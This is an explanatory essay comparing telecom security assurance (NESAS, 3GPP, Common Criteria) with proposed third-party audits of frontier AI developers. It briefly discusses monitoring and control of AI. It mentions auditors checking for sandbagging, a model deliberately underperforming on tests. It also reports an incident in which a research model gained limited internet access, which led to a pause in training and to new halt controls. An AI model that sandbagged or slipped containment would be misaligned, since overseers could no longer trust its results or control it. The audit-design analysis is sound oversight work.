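# What telecom equipment security assurance suggests for third-party assurance of AI models

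## What security assurance is and who takes part in it

Security assurance gives people evidence-based grounds for confidence that a product meets stated security requirements. It matters most to buyers who cannot check for themselves. For example, a mobile network operator may buy a base station, the equipment that connects phones by radio to the rest of the network. Its engineers can test the base station, but they did not watch the manufacturer write the software and will not read every line of it. A hospital that buys access to an AI model to summarise patient records knows even less about the product, because the model usually runs on someone else's computers and the hospital may employ nobody who could understand its inner workings.

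The mobile industry addresses the operator's problem through the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). An outside auditor examines how the manufacturer works, and a laboratory then tests the product. The hospital has no scheme as established as this, although researchers have begun to propose one.

### Assurance, accreditation and certification

3GPP, the standards partnership that specifies how mobile networks work, defined assurance in a draft study as confidence that a network product meets its security objectives (3GPP, 2013). It named evaluation as the usual way to verify assurance. Because assurance depends on what people know about a product, a well-built base station that no outsider has examined may be secure and still give its buyer little assurance. A product can also pass every test and have a flaw that none of the tests looked for. 3GPP therefore distinguished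 a product's "security baseline", which describes what strength of attack it can resist, from its "assurance level", which describes how much effort the evaluators put in.

Accreditation is an accreditation body's formal recognition that a laboratory is impartial and competent to carry out particular tests. Other countries may not recognise the accreditation, and 3GPP warned that the laboratory's results would then count there as no more than unaccredited self-evaluation.

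In 3GPP's account, the certification authority reviews the laboratory's report on a base station rather than testing the equipment itself. It checks that the evaluators applied the right criteria and methods and that their conclusions fit the evidence, and then issues a certificate. StandardsPortal, a website on standards, uses "certification" more broadly, for any written assurance by a third party that a product, process, service or person conforms to requirements.

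The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, does not accredit or certify vendors or their products under its scheme, according to its web page *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS)*. Only the test laboratories need accreditation, under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A vendor holds an audit report and an evaluation report, which the buyer still has to judge, so it is inaccurate to advertise a base station as certified under the scheme.

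### First, second and third parties

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines the usual terms for who performs an assessment. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product, as when Nokia tests a Nokia base station. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using the product, as when an operator tests equipment before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

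An assessment by a consultant whom the vendor hires and controls is still a first-party assessment. Regulators that apply consumer protection laws are among the examples of second parties because they represent users. A test by a government body is therefore not necessarily a third-party test.

Accreditation also does not make an assessor a third party. 3GPP defines self-evaluation as assessment of a product, by a standard procedure, by an accredited laboratory inside the vendor's own organisation. Third-party evaluation follows the same procedure and differs only in who does the testing. When NESAS began, GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2019) likewise allowed any entity to own a test laboratory. A vendor's own laboratory could therefore test its products under the scheme, although external auditors had to audit the vendor's processes.

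### Who does what in mobile networks

Equipment vendors develop and sell the equipment. Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had completed the NESAS assessment of their development processes by August 2020, according to Converge Digest's *GSMA advances its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2020). Operators buy the equipment and are responsible for the network. Regulations in many countries require them to run reliable and robust networks, and under NESAS they remain responsible for network design, operating procedures and the maintenance of installed equipment. Regulators and national security agencies set such duties and may add their own security requirements.

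Two industry bodies write the rules. 3GPP's security group, SA3, writes Security Assurance Specifications, which are published lists of requirements and test cases for particular types of equipment. The GSMA writes the requirements for vendors' processes and the methods that auditors and laboratories follow. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025) lists operators, vendors, auditors and test laboratories as members of the NESAS Group, which maintains the GSMA documents. Vendors therefore help write the rules they are examined against. Government agencies, whose acceptance the GSMA wants, are not listed as members.

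Strictly speaking, 3GPP writes its tests for network functions. A network function is a processing task in the network with defined behaviour and interfaces, such as the Mobility Management Entity, which keeps track of phones in a 4G network. A network product, such as one vendor's base station, contains one or more network functions and the hardware and operating system they run on. 3GPP wanted to require protection against tampering with software updates, but its specifications for a function do not cover updates to the server on which the function runs. In its 2013 study, 3GPP therefore separated requirements on the platform from requirements on the function.

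NESAS involves these parties in a fixed order. The vendor defines how it designs, builds, tests and maintains its products, compares those processes with the scheme's requirements, and signs a statement that they conform. An independent audit team then examines whether the processes are adequate and whether the vendor follows them. A vendor that passes can submit a product for evaluation. A laboratory tests one release of that product against the relevant specifications and checks evidence that the vendor built it using the audited processes. The laboratory gives its report to the vendor, which can share it with operators. Each operator decides whether the equipment is secure enough for its network.

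### Why the industry built the scheme

The GSMA had two main aims for the scheme. The first was to raise security across the industry by setting a common baseline for vendors to meet. Even a modest baseline can catch basic flaws, such as a fixed default password. If a vendor ships every unit with the same password, anyone who learns it from one unit can try it on all the others. Finding such a flaw requires someone whose job is to look for it, but no advanced analysis. 3GPP's study already contained sample tests for password management and remote management.

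The other aim was to keep the demands of operators and states from diverging. A vendor that sells in many countries may face separate requirements and a separate audit from each customer and government. NESAS is supposed to replace these with one audit, and laboratories need to run each test only once. The single audit also protects trade secrets, since only the audit team sees the vendor's internal processes. GSMA says it wanted to help vendors and operators avoid fragmented regulation, and hoped that national authorities would adopt the industry's requirements if these matched their own. It lists the savings from fewer audits and tests as benefits but gives no figures, so they are better read as aims than as proven effects.

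The work took most of a decade. In 2012, according to slides by Anand Prasad of the Japanese company NEC, 3GPP saw the need for a cost-effective and reliable way to evaluate equipment but had not agreed on a method. It began a study, aiming to admit only testable requirements. The study compared a new method with Common Criteria, an existing international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and 3GPP chose the new method. It started writing specifications in 2014, beginning with the Mobility Management Entity. Operators played a large part in this. The study's rapporteur, who edits the text and steers the work, came from Orange, and those for the next phase came from NTT DOCOMO and China Mobile.

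The GSMA approved the first release of NESAS in September 2019. At that point it ran nearly all of the scheme itself. It maintained the documents, chose a panel of auditors by open tender, published results and arranged for disputes to be settled. NCC Group (2026), a security company, reports that it was one of two global auditors when the GSMA appointed it in 2022, and that it renewed the position in June 2026. Changes in October 2022 introduced fees to make the scheme financially sustainable, and in July 2023 the GSMA allowed standards bodies other than 3GPP to write test specifications.

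Version 3.0, of 20 February 2025, made a larger change by separating the NESAS specifications from the GSMA's own scheme, which now has its own document. The specifications describe how to audit a vendor and evaluate a product. A "scheme owner" builds a working scheme on them by authorising the auditors and laboratories, deciding what to publish, and setting how long results stay valid. The GSMA is one scheme owner, and a national authority can be another. A state that wants certificates can reuse nearly all of NESAS and would need to add only a certification body and its related functions.

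### The same roles around an AI model

Most of the parties have a counterpart in AI, though some of the seats are empty.

| Role | Mobile networks | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Equipment vendor | AI developer, which trains the model |
| Buyer | Operator | Business or public body that deploys the model, such as a hospital |
| Outside assessor | Auditing organisation or independent test laboratory | Independent evaluator or auditor |
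| Author of the tests | 3GPP and other standards bodies | No settled counterpart |
| Scheme owner | GSMA or a national authority | No settled counterpart |
| Public authority | Telecom regulator or security agency | Regulator responsible for AI or for the buyer's sector |

Third-party AI assurance means the assessment of an AI model, or of its developer, by a body independent of that developer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Another department of the same company could meet that definition, although ISO/IEC would call its work first-party. The stricter meaning is more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether to believe a developer.

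The meaning of "audit" also varies. In NESAS, an audit examines the vendor's processes and an evaluation tests the product. Kim and colleagues, who borrow their terms from business accounting, use "audit" for an examination of what an AI system produces and "assurance" for one that also covers the processes. They also want assurance to be more constructive than an audit and to continue throughout a system's life. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for examinations of both systems and processes. It covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. It calls for outside experts with access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims and measure their systems and practices against standards.

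General-purpose systems fit the telecom pattern less well than simpler systems. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool that tags business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Each has a known job, much as a network function does. The same general-purpose model might summarise hospital records and write software for a bank, and nobody can list all its possible inputs and uses in advance.

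The buyers also differ. Operators belong to 3GPP and the GSMA and helped to design the tests they rely on. A hospital has no such role and probably lacks the specialists to fill one. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared, independent assessments would spare organisations like this from trying to evaluate frontier systems alone. In January 2026, however, they reported that outsiders mostly worked from public information. Developers that gave assessors deeper access usually did so under one-off contracts, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors and a body to oversee them. In telecoms, a scheme owner handles or delegates these tasks. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the proposal.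 But the conflict of interest they see in developers judging their own products is the same one that led operators to want more than vendors' own claims.

Some outside evaluators of AI are government bodies. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. These findings are useful evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer missed, but they come from particular tests on terms the developers agreed to, not from a scheme that every developer has to pass.

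Another company may also come between the original model developer and the customer. A hospital might buy its record-summarising software from a firm that took another company's model and added to it. Brundage and colleagues count such a firm as a developer if it significantly extends what the model can do, for example by training it further or connecting it to new tools, but not if it merely builds the model into a product. They add that an audit of the firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

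The comparison between telecom equipment and AI models is weakest in the division between vendor and operator. A vendor delivers a base station, and a different company runs it, with its own legal duties and its own reasons to complain if something is wrong. AI developers often run their models themselves and so fill both roles. The hospital that sends its text to such a model is then in some ways closer to a phone subscriber than to an operator, because it uses a service that the developer runs. Developers may also use a new model only inside the company, with no customer at all. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover that use too, since a model can cause harm without being sold. NESAS evaluates releases that vendors make available for deployment in operators' networks, and has no procedure for equipment that a vendor builds only for its own use.

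## One baseline or several levels of assurance

Anyone setting up an assurance scheme has to decide what a product must do to pass and how thoroughly evaluators should examine it. The scheme can apply the same requirements and scrutiny to every product, or it can offer several grades. For mobile networks, 3GPP chose a single grade for each type of equipment. Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades for AI developers.

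### Requirements and effort

The first decision sets what 3GPP called the security baseline, "a set of security requirements and environmental assumptions". The second sets the assurance level, meaning the evaluation effort.

Assumptions about the environment belong in the baseline because the same equipment can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. Core network equipment usually stands in a protected building where only insiders can touch it, while a base station often stands in an exposed place where it is hard to rule out any kind of attacker. 3GPP's sample requirements called for all products to check the identity of anyone logging in at the equipment itself, but required stronger proof, such as a smartcard or a PIN with a one-time password, only for exposed products.

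Evaluation effort has three components. Scope is how much of the product the evaluators examine, depth is how far they go into its design and code, and rigour is how formal their methods are. For example, a base station might have to refuse unencrypted connections from the engineers who manage it remotely. A laboratory could try several such connections and confirm that each one fails. It could also demand a formal proof that the base station will always refuse them. The requirement is the same in both cases, but the proof takes far more work and leaves less room for doubt.

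A scheme can check a modest baseline thoroughly or a demanding one superficially, so a buyer needs to know both the baseline and the level of assurance to judge how much confidence to place in a pass.

### How Common Criteria grades evaluations

Common Criteria, the international standard that 3GPP considered using, separates requirements from evaluation effort. It contains catalogues of possible requirements for others to choose from, whereas some of its predecessors specified what a certain type of product had to do.

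They do so in two kinds of document. A protection profile sets requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. For example, the catalogue contains a general requirement that a product record security-related events. A profile for operating systems adds that the record must include every login attempt, while one for network devices adds all administrator actions. A security target covers one product, such as one company's firewall, and describes how that product meets its requirements. The vendor writes the security target and can claim that it complies with a profile if the target's requirements are at least as strict as the profile's.

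The standard also defines seven evaluation assurance levels, which demand increasing effort. At the two lowest levels, evaluators do not check how the developer protects its design work from theft or tampering. At levels three to five, the developer must document its protective measures and the evaluators must confirm that staff apply them. The requirement is stricter at levels six and seven.

Evaluators search for vulnerabilities throughout the evaluation. For each one, they judge whether an attacker of the strength the product is supposed to withstand could exploit it. A flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit counts as "residual" and does not prevent a pass. In the official scheme, licensed laboratories do this work and national bodies certify the results. 3GPP considered borrowing the method without joining that scheme.

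The flexibility of Common Criteria makes it harder for buyers to compare evaluations, which can differ greatly in how much of each product they covered and which requirements they applied. A high assurance level might therefore refer to only a small part of a product. Protection profiles reduce the problem by setting a minimum scope for everyone who claims to comply with them. 3GPP worked from a 2012 edition of the standard. The first major revision since 2017 appeared in November 2022, according to the foreword of Common Criteria (2022).

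### How 3GPP chose a method

3GPP's study compared Common Criteria with a method tailored to mobile networks, which reused some Common Criteria ideas. Under the study's criteria for judging the two methods, results should be reproducible, meaning that a different evaluator at another time or place would reach the same result for the same product. They should also be repeatable, meaning that identical inputs under identical conditions would give identical results.

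Several of 3GPP's criteria concerned effort: how long and complex a round of testing would be, how much of it vendors would have to repeat after changing a product, and how much work 3GPP itself would need to do to maintain the method. 3GPP also asked whether bodies in several countries would recognise the results, and whether the method could adapt quickly to new attacks. Neither candidate had to meet every criterion, because 3GPP thought that effort should be in proportion to the confidence it brings.

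In version 1.2.1 of the study, dated September 2013, the conclusion already chose the tailored method, but the clause reserved for comparing the two methods contained only an editor's note that a comparison would follow. 3GPP uploaded four more versions by 20 December 2013, so the September draft may not give 3GPP's final reasons.

Other parts of the draft partly explain the preference. 3GPP wanted worked examples for both methods, but the Common Criteria annex was empty, while the tailored method's annex contained pages of sample tests. Basic questions about the Common Criteria option, including who would do what, were still open. The draft warned that nobody could call Common Criteria cost-effective without a complete list of the extra guidance it would need. The smartcard industry had already needed to write guidelines refining almost all of the standard's assurance components. Mobile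 networks would probably need something similar, because many laboratories and certification bodies lacked the skills to assess the protocols involved.

This is a fair reason to hesitate over Common Criteria, but the draft contains no cost figures for either method, so we cannot conclude that the tailored one was cheaper. Common Criteria had a clear advantage in recognition because it drew on more than 20 years of practice and had an established way to certify products, whereas the tailored method was new.

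3GPP said it chose its method because it wanted to allow accredited self-evaluation and to have a single baseline and a single level of assurance. However, its own criteria included support for several levels and several baselines. They also included a way to measure improvement from one release to the next, which the chosen method did not offer. The choice therefore depended more on what 3GPP wanted from a scheme than on how well each method met the criteria.

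The result was one baseline and one assurance level for each product class, meaning all products that implement a common set of 3GPP functions. Scope, depth and rigour stay constant within a class. Testing is mostly black-box, which means that the laboratory does not study the product's internals. 3GPP allowed exceptions where looking inside would be more efficient. For instance, encryption or the secure deletion of data may be better checked by reading the code than by observing what the product does. Laboratories do not have to produce formal proofs.

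Under the rule, a class of equipment that faces stronger attackers may still need deeper testing, and 3GPP said that the baselines of different classes should not be compared. ETSI's *Security Assurance Methodology (SCAS) for 3GPP network products* (2018), the European edition of the report that followed the study, kept the single level. The 2013 draft had left open whether 3GPP's levels might correspond to those of Common Criteria, but by 2018 3GPP treated the two as unrelated. 3GPP has since extended its methodology to network products that run as software on shared computers, as the title of ETSI's *Security Assurance Methodology (SECAM) for 3GPP virtualized network products* (2024) indicates.

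### For and against a single baseline

The main argument for a single baseline is that buyers can compare results. If two vendors' base stations go through the same tests at the same depth, an operator can compare the two reports directly. With several levels, one report might describe a quick check and the other a long investigation.

3GPP also expected a single baseline to save money. With several levels, operators might ask for different ones for the same base station, and the vendor would have to pay for several evaluations. Accreditation would also become more complicated, because not every laboratory could carry out the deepest tests. Operators often prefer uniform equipment anyway, even when some of their sites are more exposed than others.

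The argument about repeated evaluations depends on whether each level includes everything in the one below. If it did, a vendor could obtain the highest level any customer wanted and show the result to all of them. 3GPP had not decided whether higher baselines should include lower ones. Even if they did, every customer might pay for checks that only a few needed.

A common baseline also has to be acceptable to the companies that negotiate it. 3GPP wrote of finding an "average agreeable level" that would suit operators with different sites. Vendors take part in 3GPP too, and have little reason to agree to requirements that their own products fail. The baseline may therefore settle at a level that every large vendor can pass. The study contains no evidence that this happened, and some of its sample requirements, such as the strong login for exposed equipment, were demanding. But a buyer cannot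 tell from a pass alone whether the requirements were demanding.

A pass also doesn't show whether equipment can resist attackers stronger than those the baseline assumes. An operator that fears a foreign intelligence service may need much more assurance. 3GPP said such operators could arrange further evaluations outside the scheme. That is reasonable if only a few do so, but it brings back the separate demands that the scheme was meant to end.

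The scheme also gives vendors little reward for exceeding the baseline, because evaluation reports do not show operators when a product does so. Under Common Criteria, a security target can go beyond the protection profile, but 3GPP ruled this out even in its version of the Common Criteria option, in which vendors could neither add security features to the evaluation nor remove them. Reports can show where a product falls short, because 3GPP let operators accept products that met only some of the requirements.

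When no compromise works, 3GPP can create a new product class. One example in the study was the radio network controller, which manages base stations in a 3G network. Some vendors combine it with a base station, which may put it in a much more exposed place. 3GPP proposed treating the combined equipment as a separate class with its own baseline. This works as long as the number of classes stays manageable.

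### Four levels for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues take the opposite approach with their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how confident an auditor is in an audit's conclusions, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily mistake the level for a safety rating.

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
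|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Testing from outside, on several versions, with safety filters on or off | Overview documents, written statements and some interviews | Already possible |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Partial access to internals, samples of training and testing logs, and permission to remove all safeguards | Safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
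| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure and checks on the hardware | Several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, such as writing working code to attack a computer. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the AI system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditors could miss an ability that appears only after skilful prompting, and they could not detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call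 such a limited examination an audit.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's internal tests, compare written policies with what staff do, and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. They also look for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. This work can expose negligence or cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. To make AAL-2 practical, the industry needs standard methods and agreed ways to protect developers' trade secrets.

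An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment, including large training runs that the company has not disclosed. Auditors would need a reliable account of how the company uses its computing power, cryptographic records of how it trained each model to support that account, and automated tools that detect changes in a model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues consider this level very difficult to achieve at present. Even if it worked, a company might defeat it by tampering with the monitoring equipment, so a very sceptical outsider would not rely on it when the stakes were extremely high.

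AAL-4 is for such cases. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with AI safety standards. AAL-4 would require hardware that can prove what it is running and record-keeping software that has been formally proven correct. Auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, but they could still miss a method of evasion nobody had thought of.

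For now, the paper recommends that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced companies move up to AAL-2 soon. It also calls for research and early trials to make the two higher levels possible. Audits at the recommended levels can uncover mistakes and poor practice but are less likely to uncover fraud. That assurance may be enough for many buyers, but not for a government that suspects a company of hiding a dangerous model.

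The telecom scheme is more complete than the AI proposal in one respect, because it publishes the requirements that a base station must meet. The AI levels define how closely auditors look, but not what every developer must achieve. Auditors would judge a developer by its own claims and policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Two companies could therefore undergo AAL-2 audits against different commitments, and the one that promised less might keep its promises more easily. Common Criteria has the same weakness when no protection profile applies.

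### Two developers seeking the same label

Suppose two companies want to show a hospital the same safety label. One has thirty employees and a single model that summarises patient records. The other is a frontier developer whose general-purpose model can do this job and thousands of others. The developer also has more powerful models that only its own staff use.

Under the telecom design, both products would go through the same tests at the same depth. The hospital could then see which one more often invents a diagnosis or omits an allergy, errors that matter to it whichever company made the model. But the frontier model might also be able to help someone attack the hospital's computers, and tests for record summaries would not cover that. If the scheme added demanding cyberattack tests for everyone, the small company would have to pay for tests with little relevance to its product.

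3GPP would probably put the two models in separate classes. But telecom classes are based on functions that 3GPP has already specified, and a general-purpose model has no fixed function. A scheme could sort models by capability instead. Under Brundage and colleagues' one-year definition of frontier AI, however, a model could leave the frontier class only because its competitors had improved. Each class would also have its own baseline, so the two companies' labels would no longer be comparable.

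Under AI Assurance Levels, both companies could seek AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They put AAL-3 and AAL-4 at several million dollars a year. The small company might pay less for an audit of a simpler system, but even $300,000 could equal several of its employees' salaries, whereas a frontier developer would hardly notice the expense.

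The hospital would also learn less about the frontier developer than about the small company from an audit at the same level. AAL-1 concentrates on one system. That system is nearly the small company's whole business, so the audit would cover most of what matters there, but at the frontier developer it would leave out the internal models and any other training under way. If the frontier developer then paid for AAL-2, the hospital might assume that its model was safer, when the auditors had only become more certain of their findings.

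A combination of the two designs would serve the hospital better. Every model sold for summarising patient records would have to meet the same published requirements, while the depth of the examination would increase with the model's capabilities and the harm its developer could cause. Recommending AAL-1 for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the leading companies already resembles 3GPP's rule of one level per class. AI still lacks a published list of requirements, and until someone writes one, a hospital given only a level on a label will have to find out for itself what the auditors were checking for.

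## Auditing how the vendor works

NESAS auditors check a vendor against 21 published requirements on how it designs, builds, tests and maintains its equipment. The requirements are in the GSMA document FS.16, and a companion document, FS.15, describes how to carry out the audit. The audit comes before any product testing and covers practices that a laboratory cannot easily observe from a finished base station, such as whether a second engineer read the code before the vendor shipped it.

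### From the vendor's claim to the auditors' report

The vendor first defines its own processes. The GSMA does not prescribe particular tools, because development differs between vendors and sometimes between product lines of the same vendor. A vendor that has bought a competitor may run two processes side by side. The GSMA's *NESAS Assessment Methodology for Vendor Development and Product Lifecycle Processes* (FS.15, February 2025) requires vendors to submit every process they use for the products they want evaluated.

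The vendor then assesses itself and fills in a conformance claim, a form that lists the 21 requirements with a space beside each for "C" (compliant) or "NC" (non-compliant). An authorised representative signs the form to confirm that it is an honestly held view, given in good faith. The signature proves nothing about the code, but if auditors later find that nobody reviewed the code, the company has made a false statement as well as neglected its reviews.

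The scheme owner refers the vendor to authorised auditing organisations, which must be independent of the vendor. The vendor first gives the auditors documents that describe its processes and explain why it thinks they meet each requirement. The auditors read these and then meet the vendor to point out which requirements seem unmet, sorting the problems into major issues, minor issues and observations. The vendor can ask for four to eight weeks to supply what is missing, and the auditors review the new material in a second round.

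Once the documents look complete, the auditors visit a site where engineers use the processes. The GSMA expects the visit to take about four days. In its sample agenda, the auditors spend the first day on design, the second on code review and testing, the third on building and releasing software, and the fourth mostly on documentation, vulnerabilities and staff training. They interview engineers, watch them work, and check that the engineers understand the processes and have the resources to follow them.

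Four days is too short to check everything, so the auditors work from samples. In its guidance for auditors, the GSMA requires that samples be representative and that the vendor not know beforehand which items the auditors will pick. For example, an auditor might ask how many communication protocols the vendor has tested with malformed messages, choose a few, and demand the records for those. A vendor can prepare for a visit, but forging records for every protocol would be much harder than forging them for a few it knew the auditor would check.

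The audit report gives a result for each requirement, the steps the auditors took and the improvements they consider necessary. The auditors and the vendor must agree that the draft reflects what happened, and both sign the final version. The report records a cryptographic hash of each document the auditors examined, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Someone who has the report and a document can therefore check years later whether it is the one the auditors saw. Auditing organisations must keep their records for at least ten years.

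A vendor that fails one requirement fails the whole audit, so excellent manuals cannot make up for slow security fixes. The rule is less strict in practice, because a vendor can correct a failing and have the auditors check again within the three months allowed for the audit. Some requirements also leave room for judgement. For instance, vendors must ensure that code is "appropriately reviewed in accordance with an appropriate coding standard", which they could do in many ways.

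Outsiders cannot easily find out how often vendors fail, because the scheme owner needs the vendor's agreement to publish even a summary. Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE all met the requirements in the early audits that Converge Digest reported, so an operator could not have used the overall result to choose between them.

### Five of the requirements

The latest version of GSMA's *Security requirements for Vendor Development and Product Lifecycle Processes* (2025) listed on its web page is 3.0, dated 20 February 2025. The guidance for auditors reproduces the document's requirements and adds what auditors should check and what evidence the test laboratory should later receive. Five of the requirements show their range.

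| Requirement | What the vendor must do | What the auditors check | What the laboratory receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code review | Review new and changed code against a coding standard, using automated tools where feasible | Guidelines for every programming language in use, and whether engineers fix faults before adding code to the product | Samples of reviews or reports from the tools |
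| Source code governance | Allow no change to the product without appropriate control | A random selection of changes, each followed from start to finish | A sample of code changes |
| Security testing | Test security functions, look for vulnerabilities and try unexpected inputs, in conditions similar to a real network | The test plan, and samples of test cases, scans and fault reports | The plan, test reports and scan reports |
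| Unique release identifier | Give every released software version an identifier that maps to a specific build | Whether they can trace a release back to its source code | The identifier of the release |
| Vulnerability remedy process | Assess flaws in released products and send fixes to affected operators on the schedule agreed in their contracts | Fault reports and the time the vendor took to issue fixes | Example fault reports, an analysis of vulnerabilities and release notes |

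The requirements support one another. Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed message crashes a base station. The release identifier lets an operator check whether its base stations run the faulty version. The vendor can search its records for the change that introduced the fault and see who made and reviewed it. Under a separate requirement, the vendor must be able to release the fix without bundling it with new features that the operator would have to test first. Another requires the vendor to analyse the root cause of security flaws and improve its process accordingly, perhaps by adding the malformed message to its routine tests.

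### Tying the audit to one product

Auditing a vendor's process does not show that the vendor used it for a particular base station. Under management standards such as the quality standard ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, auditors return periodically to check that the company still follows its processes. Under NESAS, the test laboratory instead checks that the vendor followed the audited process for each product the laboratory evaluates.

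The vendor prepares a compliance declaration, in which it names the audited processes it used to build the product and provides evidence for each requirement. The last column of the table shows the kind of evidence it might include. The auditors have finished by then, so their report has to describe the evidence the laboratory should expect. The laboratory then decides whether the evidence is convincing, a step known as evidence evaluation. In its methodology for laboratories, GSMA (2025) requires the same laboratory to test the product as well.

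The GSMA holds that an evaluation report is meaningful to an operator only if it contains both the test results and the result of the evidence evaluation, because the evidence links the tested product to the audited processes. For example, the vendor with two development processes might have an audit report for the better one but build a new base station with the other. The audit report would be accurate but would not apply to the base station. The evidence evaluation should expose the mismatch, because the code changes and test reports would come from a process the audit report doesn't cover.

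Product tests would also be insufficient without evidence about the vendor's process. The operator would know that one release passed a fixed set of tests, but not whether the vendor could fix a flaw quickly or had built the untested parts carefully. An operator keeps network equipment for years and installs many updates, so it depends on the vendor's practices long after the laboratory has finished testing.

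The link is weaker than the audit itself because auditors pick samples without warning, whereas the vendor assembles the compliance declaration and could choose its best examples. If evidence for a requirement does not exist, the vendor can give a written justification instead. The GSMA also wants vendors to be able to produce the evidence with little work beyond normal industry practice. These concessions keep evaluations affordable, but they make the evaluations depend more on the laboratory's willingness to challenge the vendor.

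### The same audit at an AI developer

Many AI developers already publish safety frameworks, which are similar to a vendor's written processes. They set out how the developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison of these frameworks, nine of them, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. According to METR, the frameworks of xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. An auditor can check a benchmark score against a limit more easily than they can check a panel's judgement.

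OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains a rule that an auditor could check. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. To follow the rule, OpenAI must first test for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

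An auditor could follow one model, such as OpenAI's Astra, through these steps, much as a NESAS auditor follows a code change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that the company had earlier assessed that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and concluded after further evaluations that it did. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

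An auditor would ask for dated records such as these:

| Record | What the auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| Test plan and thresholds | Whether staff set the thresholds before they saw the results |
| Identifier of the tested model | Whether customers received that version or one that OpenAI had trained further |
| Full results and a description of the test setup | Whether every planned test took place, and with which tools and safeguards around the model |
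| Advisory group's recommendation | Whether the group had the results when it gave its advice |
| Leadership's decision | Whether leaders followed the advice and, if not, what reasons they gave |
| Log of safeguards being switched on | Whether the safeguards were working by the time the framework required them |

The last record matters especially for Astra because a model at the Critical threshold has other deadlines besides release. OpenAI suspected that Astra was at that level before concluding that it was. An auditor would want to know when the first signs appeared and which safeguards protected the model while the evaluations continued. The two published assessments provide two dates, and the rest of the information would have to come from internal records.

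Tracing an AI model is also harder than tracing base station software. A unique identifier for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would show whether the tested and released weights match. But the product that customers use also includes instructions, tools and safety filters, which the developer can change without changing the weights, so an identifier for an AI release would have to cover the whole package.

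OpenAI added several commitments after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. It also reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

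The halt mechanism would be the easiest of these to audit. An auditor could order an unannounced halt, time it, and ask who else has the authority to order one. For the reviews, the auditor could compare each approval date with the date staff or customers first used the model.

The November account also covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for desired results, could continue. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

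An auditor can check that a safety case existed before training continued, and that the experiments it cites took place and had the reported results. Judging whether the argument succeeds is a different task, since two competent experts might read the same safety case and disagree about whether a model that behaved well in a contained test will behave well with more freedom. Confirming that the document is complete would not resolve that disagreement.

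A conformance claim has a further advantage over a safety case or a safety framework, which is that someone other than the developer writes the requirements. A developer that writes its own can make them easy to meet, and the rule that failing one requirement means failing overall would give it more reason to do so. For example, a requirement to minimise risks "sufficiently" is hard to fail. NESAS also uses vague words, but its guidance for auditors describes what evidence should count for each requirement. AI auditors would need similar guidance for a pass to mean much the same thing at different developers.

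### Whether a good process makes a good product

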